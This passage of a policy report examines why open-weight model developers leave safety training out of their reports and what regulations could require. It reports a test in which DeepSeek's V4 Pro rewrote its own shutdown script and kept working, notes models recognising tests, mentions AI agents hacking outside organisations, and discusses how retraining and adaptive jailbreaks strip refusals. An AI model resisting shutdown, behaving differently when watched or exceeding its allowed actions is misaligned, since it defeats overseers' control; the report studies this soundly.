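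Business model looks like a better explanation for the scores. The three highest scorers in the index (IBM, AI21 and Writer) all sell mainly to other businesses, and the four business-focused companies averaged more than twice as much as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Business customers may demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks. However, all four also submitted their own reports, and companies that did so generally scored higher. AI21 gained 19 points by responding to its first scores. Neither factor fully explains the results, since Meta also submitted a report and did badly, and Amazon, the fourth business-focused company, scored only 39.

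A developer's habits best explain its style of documentation. Chae and colleagues found that model cards from the same developer tended to resemble each other, and that the use of safety keywords varied more with the developer than with a model's popularity or technical features. OpenAI's similar profiles for o3 and gpt-oss fit this pattern.

A developer's past disclosures don't reliably predict what it will disclose about its next model. Meta went from seven "described" safety answers for Llama 3 to none for Llama 4, and DeepSeek went from five for R1 to none for V4. In 2025, Alibaba published one of the least complete safety accounts in the table, for Qwen3, and one of the most complete, for SafeRL.

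## Why developers leave safety training out of their reports

Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have each described safety training in detail at least once, so they know how to write about it. Casper and colleagues surveyed safeguards specific to open weights, such as resistance to hostile retraining, and suggest three explanations for the missing entries: developers aren't using the safeguards, they are using them without documenting them, or effective versions don't exist yet. The same explanations could apply to refusal tuning.

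### Skipped, unreported or impossible

A lack of effective methods is a good explanation for why developers leave tamper resistance out of their reports. Casper and colleagues report that hostile fine-tuning undoes standard safety training within dozens of steps, and that even a much longer attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. But a lack of methods doesn't explain well why developers leave out refusal tuning, since Mu and colleagues showed that it works on ordinary prompts.

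Developers either skipped refusal tuning or did it and left it out of their reports. A researcher can look for evidence by sending the same harmful prompts to a developer's base model and its finished model. If both refuse equally often, the developer probably did little safety training. If the finished model refuses far more, it learned to do so during post-training, though perhaps only by copying a teacher model. The developer's internal records would show what training it did. Casper and colleagues also describe cryptographic "proof of training" methods, which could let a developer prove that it had applied a particular kind of safety fine-tuning without revealing its data. These methods still require far too much computation to be practical for models with billions of parameters.

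R1 is the clearest case of unreported safety work, because DeepSeek must have built the safety reward model described in its *Nature* paper before releasing R1. Alibaba probably did some safety training on Qwen3 as well, since it later called its assistant models "safety-aligned". GLM-5's report doesn't mention safety in post-training, but GLM-5.2 handled most harmful requests safely in Thinking Machines' FORTRESS results. V4 Pro did much worse, which could mean that it had little safety training or that its safety training focused on other subjects.

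DeepSeek's V4 report never mentions safety training, so it doesn't explain the omission. Readers can only infer a reason from what developers published and when.

### Rivals can copy capability recipes too

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai disclose more about their capability training than about their safety training. Fear of helping competitors doesn't explain this well, because a company with that fear should guard its capability recipe at least as closely, since skills are a large part of what attracts users.

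Developers have good reasons to publish their capability methods. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers at Chinese labs see open releases as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community. The companies also hope that people who adopt the free models will later pay for related services. Publishing a clever training method helps with both aims, probably more than a paragraph on refusals would.

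Competition better explains why OpenAI left out most details of gpt-oss's safety training. OpenAI also withheld the data and rewards it used to train the model's other skills, as a company protecting trade secrets would.

Competition could also rush developers into leaving things out of their reports. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, DeepSeek published its R1 report two days after launch, Z.ai took about a week and a half for GLM-4.5, and Alibaba took two weeks for Qwen3. But Moonshot published its Kimi K2 report within two and a half weeks of launch and still included a section on safety evaluations. DeepSeek also had enough room in its V4 report to cover 36 categories of everyday writing.

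### What an attacker could learn

Security is a more respectable reason for leaving out safety training. If a developer explains exactly how a model learned to refuse, someone may find it easier to get around the refusals, though how much easier depends on which details the report gives.

| Detail | Help to someone who has the weights | Example of a developer that published it |
|---|---|---|
| Training method and reward | Little: retraining removes refusals whatever the method | Alibaba, for Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
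| Number of safety examples | Almost none | DeepSeek, for R1 |
| Error rates | Little: the attacker can measure them | Thinking Machines, for Inkling |
| Exact prompts and answers | Some: ready-made jailbreaks and material for retraining | Ai2, for Olmo 3 |
| Rules of an external filter | None, unless the attacker is targeting a service that uses the filter | DeepSeek, for part of R1's hosted filter |

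Keeping the details of safety training secret protects a hosted model much more than an open-weight one. An attacker who can only send messages to ChatGPT has to guess where its refusals are weak, but anyone who downloads gpt-oss can retrain it to remove the refusals.

Publishing safety data might expose gaps in a company's closed models if it uses the same data for its open-weight and closed models. OpenAI, for example, used its latest safety data for gpt-oss. Developers also have a reason to keep test questions private, because other developers could train on them and make the scores meaningless.

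Both arguments justify withholding prompts and filter rules, but not the method, the number of examples or the error rates, all of which the main Qwen3 and V4 reports omit. Security concerns may have influenced OpenAI, but they can't explain the omissions in those two reports.

### Distillation and embarrassing results

Describing safety data means explaining who or what wrote it, which could be legally awkward if a rival's model did. On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate in general, but says these accounts broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. That same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek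 employees had found ways around OpenAI's access limits to harvest its models' outputs. In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

China's commerce ministry called US allegations of distillation groundless and said the practice was common throughout the industry (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). When US officials made similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

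If a developer trained on a rival's outputs without permission, it would have a reason not to name the source. That would explain why its report doesn't identify who wrote the answers used in capability and safety training, but not why the report omits refusal rules or error rates, which a developer can publish without admitting anything about its data.

The timing also fits only partly. Alibaba and Z.ai wrote their Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 reports in 2025, before the February accusations, and neither was among the three companies Anthropic named then. DeepSeek was one of the three, and it released V4 two months later. It could have become more cautious about its data in those two months, but V4's report doesn't show whether it did.

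The accusations mostly concern skills, but longform.social's second-hand summary of Anthropic's claims lists "censorship-safe outputs" among the targets. If the summary is accurate, some of the alleged copying involved answers to politically sensitive questions, which would bring it much closer to safety post-training.

Developers may also fear bad publicity. V4 Pro scored lowest of the seven models in Thinking Machines' FORTRESS table for handling harmful requests, and DeepSeek would gain little by publishing such a score alongside its coding results. Yet DeepSeek published R1's unflattering results after *Nature*'s reviewers raised concerns, and OpenAI reported several tests on which gpt-oss did worse than o4-mini. An unreported low score may also reflect a lack of safety training.

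Rager and colleagues found political refusals in a version of R1. A complete behaviour policy for such a model would put those refusals in writing for an international audience. The embarrassment could also make a Chinese developer reluctant to publish one, but Alibaba did include politically sensitive topics in the policy it published for Qwen3Guard.

### What researchers get credit for

Technical reports are partly scientific papers, and developers want other researchers to use the methods in them. Developers with this aim would describe safety training when the method is new or when reviewers ask for it, and skip routine work. Alibaba and DeepSeek both fit this explanation. Alibaba wrote about safety in detail once safety was the subject of the paper, and DeepSeek added most of its account of R1's safety during peer review.

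Casper and colleagues think that private companies currently have limited incentives to research and develop robust safeguards for frontier open-weight models, and that researchers who work on these safeguards take a high risk for a limited reward. They are discussing building safeguards, so applying their view to reporting is an inference. Showing that researchers get less credit for describing safety training would require data on citations and careers.

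Scientific reward can't be the whole explanation either. V4's win rate on emails and letters won't impress many researchers, so DeepSeek probably published it for potential users, who have more reason to care about emails than about the training algorithm. Those users might also want to know how often V4 refuses harmless requests.

### Safeguards outside the weights

Some developers may do most of their safety work in the hosted service and so have little to report about the model itself. Alibaba has come close to saying this. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, quotes a February 2024 white paper in which Alibaba traced much of the risk to malicious users and called controls on users one of the most effective measures. Two months later, Alibaba argued that regulators should be more lenient about training data and rely more on restricting outputs.

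R1 partly fits this explanation, since DeepSeek rated it considerably safer with the hosted filter. But DeepSeek had also trained a safety reward model, so it still had plenty of safety training to describe.

A hosted filter also doesn't protect customers who run the model themselves. DeepSeek has reportedly installed its models on site for Chinese public-sector clients, and Meinhardt and colleagues cite a count of at least 72 local government agencies using localised versions by March 2025. Those clients need either safe weights or their own filters.

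### Documents for the regulator

Chinese developers may write their most complete account of safety training for the government. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that they require providers whose services could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The measures apply to public services and exempt internal research and use, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). They therefore affect DeepSeek's chatbot more directly than its downloadable weights.

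In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise used official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 to reconstruct how registration worked. A developer submitted a self-assessment, its data annotation rules, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gave provincial internet regulators accounts for testing the model. If officials didn't like the answers, the developer fine-tuned the model and tried again, sometimes for several rounds. The authorities published only the successful filings and kept the test results private.

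A national standard now sets out what developers should test. Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) took effect in November 2025 and builds on a 2024 document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, Z.ai's partner on GLM, were among the organisations that drafted it. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

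- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting separatism or promoting terrorism
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy
- two failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive services such as medicine

It then specifies three tests of the model's answers:

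| Test | Question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | At least 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, covering the first two groups of risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500, on subjects such as Chinese history, ethnicity, gender and health | 300 | At most 5% refused |

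With samples of 300, a model can pass if it answers up to 15 questions it should refuse and refuses up to 15 it should answer. A developer that follows the standard has therefore measured both error rates missing from the V4 and Qwen3 reports. The 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw output, so a developer can't meet it with an external filter alone.

The standard also separates "functional" annotation, which teaches a model to do tasks, from "safety" annotation. This is nearly the same as the division between capability and safety post-training. Developers must write separate rules for each type, and a reviewer must approve every safety example, while functional examples need only spot checks. A developer that follows the standard could answer several of the comparison grid's safety questions from its own files.

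These tests have large gaps. The list of 31 risks doesn't name biological weapons or cyberattacks, so V4 could pass and still do badly on FORTRESS. Bit Wise notes that the 2024 draft's tests focus on political content and don't require jailbreak attempts, and that developers run the tests themselves. A model can also score well by being overcautious on questions outside the set it should answer. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tested several models on 2,303 questions and attributed their high compliance to refusals of ambiguous or borderline questions.

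The standard is formally a recommendation, but in practice it is the benchmark for registering large models, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026). Bit Wise reports that provincial regulators often ask for more. NetEase, which sells compliance services, advised developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97% on the questions a model should refuse. China had not passed a comprehensive AI law by October 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), so the filing system still relies on narrower measures like these.

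Given China's filing rules, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai probably did some safety training on the models behind their public chatbots. The rules don't explain why the companies leave that work out of their reports. The standard requires services to tell the public about their limitations and intended uses, but not about refusal training. A developer could still describe that training, as DeepSeek eventually did for R1. Meta and Google also disclosed little about safety training for Llama 4 and Gemma 4, though American companies don't need a Chinese filing for models they offer only outside China.

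### Developers disclose more when someone asks

The best-supported explanation is that developers treat reporting their safety training as a low priority. DeepSeek described R1's safety training after peer reviewers pressed it, and Chinese developers give regulators their annotation rules because they have to. Wan and colleagues report a similar effect in the 2024 edition of their transparency index, the first to ask companies to submit their own reports. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and every company scored in both years disclosed something new. Companies were therefore willing to share much of what they had seemed to be keeping secret.

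Six of the 13 companies scored in 2025, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not submit a report of their own when asked. Companies can usually decline without penalty because, as Bengio and colleagues note, most AI risk management is still voluntary. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends mostly on how much a company prioritizes transparency, and less on industry-wide pressures. That would explain why Meta and DeepSeek could go from a detailed account of safety to almost none within one or two releases.

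Explanations for these omissions are still inferences, because outsiders can't tell whether a section was neglected or removed by a lawyer. Trade secrecy is a reasonable explanation for gpt-oss, and reliance on hosted filters may partly explain DeepSeek's omissions. Fear of exposing distilled data or attracting bad publicity remains a guess. The simplest way to test these guesses would be to ask DeepSeek for V4's two refusal rates. It has probably already measured them for the Chinese authorities, and disclosing them would reveal nothing about where its data came from.

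## What harm selective disclosure could cause

Surveys by Casper, Chae, Wan and their colleagues all found large gaps in developers' documentation, but none traced a real injury to a missing report. Chae and colleagues say that how better documentation affects misuse is an open question. They suggest comparing misuse rates for well-documented and poorly documented models and running experiments on how people build on these models, but they expect causation to be hard to establish. So far, researchers have observed only some of the steps that would lead to each possible harm and can only suppose the others.

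### Protections that don't come with the download

A company might try a model on the developer's website, like how it behaves, and then download the weights to run on its own computers. If some of the good behaviour came from filters on the developer's servers, the company loses that protection, perhaps without realising it.

Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, measured how much protection a company can lose this way. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) assesses the August 2026 version of V4 Pro for five areas of risk: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no veto over the findings. Concordia AI tested the model with and without additional guardrails, and compared it with the April version and with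 models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI.

Faisal (2026) describes a test in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* in which V4 Pro worked in an environment containing a script that would switch it off once it had finished its task. The model rewrote the script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. In one run, it made the script print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working.

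These percentages don't predict how often V4 Pro would resist a shutdown in ordinary use. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Faisal reports signs of this in 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs. Concordia AI itself advises caution about these results.

The jailbreak tests probably matter more to most companies. Attacks that adapted to V4 Pro's answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but readers who remember only that result will overestimate the safety of the model they download.

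The chain from a hosted filter to an injury has five steps:

| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The hosted service is safer than the weights alone | Observed | Concordia AI's tests of V4 Pro, DeepSeek's own tests of R1 |
| The developer doesn't explain what the download lacks | Partly observed | Nothing in V4's technical report, though DeepSeek did warn R1's users |
| A company assumes that the download is equally safe | Plausible | None |
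| The company runs the model without adding its own protections | Plausible | None |
| The model harms someone whom the protections would have spared | Plausible | None |

A company with security staff is unlikely to make the mistake in the third step. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and red-team testing among the responsibilities of organisations that run that model themselves. A smaller firm may read only the hosting provider's page. NVIDIA's catalogue page *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* describes the August model as "ready for commercial or non-commercial use". It also states that NVIDIA didn't develop the model and links to DeepSeek's model card, so the customer depends on what DeepSeek chose to write there.

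Future model cards may contain more because, according to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's December policy requires them to include a statement on the risks the company evaluated and its reasons for publishing the model. This statement would help a small firm much more if it also named the protections that the hosted service has and the download doesn't.

### What outsiders had to find out by testing

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without a published safety framework. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, then gave the model tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve medicine or weapons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the main results but not the number of tasks. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in ability, and it refused none of the tasks. Opus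 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it, so the comparison of the two models' hacking skill is incomplete.

The results of other tests of GLM-5.2 were less stark. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that the model would help develop software exploits, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. But it seemed potentially harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. In Thinking Machines' FORTRESS results, GLM-5.2 handled 71.3% of harmful requests safely.

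The results can all be correct, since the prompts differed, but we can't tell from them what Z.ai intended. Z.ai may have decided that GLM-5.2 should help with hacking tasks because people who defend computer systems need the same skills. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face did use GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, although SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks such benefits are overstated. Or Z.ai may never have trained the model to refuse these tasks. Z.ai could have explained which in a paragraph, and a company choosing a model would want to know, because a deliberate policy will probably carry over to the next version and an oversight may not.

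Several organisations also measured GLM-5.2's hacking skills. AISI found it about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved none of the challenges in a suite of long attack scenarios, often completing the early stages but failing to build on them. Most of this work would have been worth doing even if Z.ai had published a long safety chapter, since an evaluator shouldn't take a developer's word for how dangerous its model is. The avoidable work was establishing basic facts about refusals, which Z.ai could have supplied when it released the model.

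For V4, outsiders may have had to wait months for such facts. In July 2026, the cloud company Ubicloud published *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra*, which it had commissioned from the firm Superagent. To its authors' knowledge, it was the first public study of these models' safety. If so, people had been using V4 for nearly three months before one appeared. All three open-weight models did worse than Claude Opus 4.8, and the study attributes part of the gap to material exposed in their written reasoning.

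DeepSeek could have warned users about this in April, as OpenAI had done for gpt-oss. A firm building a chatbot on V4 had no such warning.

Duplicated work and delay are therefore the best-documented harms, and they are fairly modest. Nobody has shown that anyone was harmed during those three months because of what V4's users didn't know.

### Hidden heritage

A model's hidden heritage, as Chae and colleagues call it, can include biases as well as refusals. If a developer doesn't name the models whose outputs it used for training, users can't trace either one to its source or judge what else the model might have inherited.

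A flaw in DeepSeek-R1 shows why selective disclosure could matter. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that R1 wrote significantly less secure code when a coding task mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. These mentions should have made no difference to the code. One, for example, said that the customer was a financial institution based in Tibet. Few users would think to test for this flaw, and DeepSeek itself may not have known about it.

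Suppose another developer trains a model on R1's answers. If the developer names R1, a user who hears about CrowdStrike's finding knows to check the new model too. Ai2 made this possible for Olmo 3 Think by disclosing that R1 had written the answers to its safety prompts. The flaw may well not have carried over, since it concerns code and Ai2 filtered out answers that reflected Chinese political values, but Olmo's users have a reason to check for it. Users of a model with an unnamed teacher would have to find the flaw by chance.

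Researchers at Graphistry, a security company, suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5 ...", according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The suggestion is unproven, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios' request for comment.

SaferAI found that Opus 4.7, an earlier version of one of the supposed teachers, constantly refused hacking tasks, while GLM-5.2 refused none. Graphistry may be wrong about the source, or Z.ai could have copied only answers to tasks the teacher didn't refuse, or trained the refusals away afterwards. So even if the teacher were confirmed, users couldn't tell which habits the student inherited without also knowing which answers the developer kept.

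Many companies use one model to check the output of another. This check could also catch less than they expect if both models learned from the same teacher model, because they may miss the same flaws. This risk is plausible, but CrowdStrike's finding is about the code that R1 wrote, not whether a related model would catch the flaws in it.

### Safety work that others can't build on

Concordia AI found that V4 Pro became much safer between April and August but couldn't establish why. It tested the model through an API, which lets outsiders send prompts and read answers but doesn't show them how the model was trained. Another developer that wants the same improvement needs to know whether DeepSeek added refusal examples, changed a reward or did something else.

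The cause of a safety improvement also affects how long it lasts once people modify the weights. Concordia AI warned that the gains depend on safeguards that skilled attackers can get around (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*). Removing dangerous knowledge before training could hold up better against hostile retraining than adding refusal examples. Readers can't tell from the released model's safety score which method produced the improvement.

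The progress the field loses this way is hard to estimate because nobody can count the experiments researchers would have run with better information. The benefits of disclosure are easier to see. Alibaba built its Qwen3-4B-SafeRL experiment on prompts Ai2 had published, and Rager and colleagues used Ai2's data to find out how many refused topics their audit had missed. Both projects would have been harder, and the second perhaps impossible, if Ai2 had published only a safety score.

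### Scores that reassure too much

A published score can mislead more than silence, because a reader who finds nothing on safety at least knows that something is missing. Chae and colleagues describe one form of this problem as "safetywashing", which means creating an appearance of robust safety through disclosures or formal metrics that don't make a system meaningfully safer. They take the term from a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues on whether AI safety benchmarks actually measure safety progress. Such benchmarks may partly measure general ability, in which case a developer can present a more capable model as safer without having done any safety work.

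This objection applies to SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test that Z.ai used for GLM-4.5. GLM-4.5 scored well on the test's questions about illegal activities, but GLM-5.2, a later model in the same family, refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks. The models and tests are different, so the GLM-5.2 result doesn't disprove the earlier score. But a customer who had relied on that score to predict how GLM-5.2 would handle hacking requests would have been badly wrong.

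The choice of prompts can have as large an effect. OpenAI published gpt-oss's results on both an older, easier set of harmful prompts and a newer one. If it had published only the near-perfect results on the older set, every number would have been accurate, but most readers would still have been misled.

Readers also need to know whether the model recognised the test. Bengio and colleagues write that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could allow dangerous capabilities to go undetected. Concordia AI checked its logs for signs that models had recognised the test and reported what it found. Without such a check, readers may not know whether a model with a very good score behaved well partly because it recognised a familiar benchmark.

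An announcement of safety work can reassure in the same way. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The next month, researchers at Anthropic found that simple attacks usually got past those safeguards (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and compared GLM-5.3 unfavourably with its own models, so its account should be treated with some caution. The delay may still have made GLM-5.3 safer, but outsiders would need results from before and after it to judge that.

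There is decent evidence that scores and announcements can give a false impression. Only the companies themselves could show that relying on such an impression harmed them, and they have little reason to publicize the mistake.

### Why the harm may be small

Users can test a model themselves, and Ubicloud's study shows that some do. They would need to test even if every developer wrote a perfect report. Chae and colleagues cite earlier research that found a significant gap between developers' performance claims and results in independent use. On this view, a missing safety section does very little harm to a careful company, which would never have trusted it anyway.

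Independent testing works for large companies and famous models, but less well for a small firm that wants to use an obscure one. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, points out that hundreds of public benchmarks measure what models can do, while almost nothing systematic covers their safety. Developers measure safety privately and have no obligation to publish the results, so a firm that wants to run its own tests must build or buy much of what it needs. Concordia AI's work also suggests that a simple test isn't enough, given how far V4 Pro's scores fell once attackers adapted to its answers. Even with better tests, the firm couldn't find out who wrote the training examples.

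Another objection is that disclosure creates paperwork. Chae and colleagues cite research on nutrition labels and privacy notices showing that mandatory disclosures often fail to inform the people they are meant for, cost a lot to produce and can crowd out more useful information. They reply that model cards have more expert readers than food packaging does. This is only partly convincing, since their own survey found many safety sections made up of general disclaimers, which expert readers evidently hadn't prevented.

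Although the objection is a good one against long forms, it is weak against short, specific facts. Alibaba described the safety training of Qwen3-4B-SafeRL in only about two pages. A developer could make its documentation shorter and more useful by replacing general warnings with its model's two error rates.

The most serious objection is that anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, so it hardly matters how the developer taught it to refuse. CFG reports that thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open-weight models are already available on Hugging Face. Someone planning a crime can download one and doesn't need a technical report. The objection is largely right about deliberate misuse by determined people. In that case, outsiders most need to know how capable the model is without its refusals, which a description of refusal tuning doesn't cover.

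Much of the potential harm involves no attacker. CrowdStrike's prompts, for example, were routine coding requests. A clinic might install a model that refuses ordinary questions about overdoses, or a counselling service might use one that answers a suicidal teenager with a stock apology. Such organisations don't want to remove a model's safety training, and they will generally run the model much as the developer released it.

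## Which reporting rules could work

A clinic that installs an open-weight model would benefit from a few facts about how the model refuses requests, but no current law clearly entitles the clinic to them. Governments, conferences and hosting sites could all help. Their options differ in how much they burden the developer, whether outsiders can check the disclosures, how much the disclosures would help an attacker, and whether the rule covers the models people actually use. The laws that exist as of December 2026 are weakest at covering those models.

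### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act has the most detailed reporting rules for general-purpose AI models, a category that includes large language models. Under the law's text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer must:

- document the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and show this to regulators on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations
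- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used in training

Article 53(2) frees open-source models from the first two duties. To qualify, the developer must use a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model, and must publish the weights and information on architecture and usage. The amended text of the Act, in force since July 2026, keeps this exemption.

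The exemption removes the two duties that could cover refusal training. It is based on the assumption that open models are already transparent. EU lawmakers noted in the Act's recitals, which give the reasons for its rules, that releasing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about its training data, so they kept the requirement to publish a summary of that data for open models too. The same reasoning applies to safety training, since the weights don't show who wrote the refusals.

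The exemption could also discourage licence terms that ban misuse. Qwen3 should qualify because its Apache licence allows any use. Llama may not, because Meta's licence bans harmful uses. Chae and colleagues point out that the documentation duties still apply to open-weight models without a free and open-source licence. A developer could therefore reduce its paperwork by dropping its restrictions on use.

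### Which models cross the threshold

Models with "systemic risk" lose the exemption. The Act presumes this status when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or single arithmetic steps. A common estimate for pre-training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

because each parameter needs about two operations to make a prediction and four more to learn from it. Applied to four models, this gives:

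| Model | Parameters used per token | Pre-training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |

Only Llama 3 crosses the threshold, and Meta had already described its safety training in detail. The newer models use a small part of their parameters for each token, so training them takes much less computation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is probably below the threshold too. Its training took 2.1 million chip-hours, which comes to 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations if each chip ran continuously at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Post-training adds to these totals, but probably not enough to matter for these models.

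The European Commission can also treat a model as a systemic risk because it is very capable or has a significant impact on the EU market for other reasons. The developer must then notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure, even if it is open-source, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. This power could close much of the gap, but the Commission would have to use it model by model.

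### A form that regulators may read

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a *Model Documentation Form*. The form has space for about 400 words on the stages of training and what the developer optimised the model for, and another 300 on how the developer obtained its data, including how it annotated examples and which models generated synthetic ones. The seven written fields on training and data add up to about 2,000 words, which is very little work for a company that trains large models.

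A developer could answer much of the comparison grid in that space, but could also comply without answering any of it well. The form's sample answer has one sentence on post-training, which mentions only the aim of a better-aligned, more helpful model and ten passes over human preference data. That sentence would count only as "stated" in the grid. The form has no field for refusal rules or safety test results.

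The public never sees the form. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can request only the items it strictly needs and must keep them confidential. Companies that build on the model automatically receive its intended uses, the use policy and a general account of how the developer processed the data, but not the description of the training stages or the number of training examples. The AI Office can get that number to two significant figures, and national authorities can get it to one.

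The Code's safety and security chapter goes further, but it covers only systemic-risk models. Developers who sign it tell the AI Office how they intend a model to behave, including which topics it should refuse. They have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Of these rules, the chapter comes closest to requiring a behaviour policy, but it probably covers only one of the four models in the table.

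### The first requests for information

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

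The EU has sent more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia questions about safety, security and how they train their models, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests are a preliminary step and may not lead to a formal investigation. The Commission didn't name the companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether Alibaba or DeepSeek was among them.

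The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin reports in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). The outcome of this first real test of enforcement probably won't settle how much a developer must write about refusals.

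### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Qwen3's largest model was trained with about a twentieth of that number.

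Chae and colleagues conclude that SB 53 doesn't apply to most open-weight models, since the few models known or expected to pass its training-compute threshold are closed. Meta's Muse Spark Open could be an exception. Meta easily meets the revenue condition, so whether the law applies depends on how much compute was used to train the model.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. Large developers must publish a safety protocol and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A company could comply with either state's law without disclosing how often its model refuses harmless requests.

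| Rule | Must the developer describe safety post-training? | Who sees the description |
|---|---|---|
| EU, exempt open-source model | No | Nobody, though the public gets a summary of the training content |
| EU, other general-purpose model | Only in general terms, as part of training | Regulators, on request |
| EU, systemic-risk model under the Code | Yes, including topics to refuse | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |
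| California, SB 53 | No, only measures against catastrophic risk | The public, with redactions |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, only a safety protocol | The public, with redactions |

The EU could improve its rules without passing a new law. Article 53 of the AI Act lets the Commission update the lists of required information, so it could add both error rates to what developers must give companies that build on a model. Extending that duty to exempt open-source models would require amending the Act.

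### A safety card with a missing row

Chae and colleagues designed a safety card that a developer would publish alongside an open-weight model. It starts with the model's heritage, where the developer lists other models that generated training data, scored answers or served as teachers, and marks whether they influenced the new model's refusals. The developer also estimates what share of the alignment data came from those other models.

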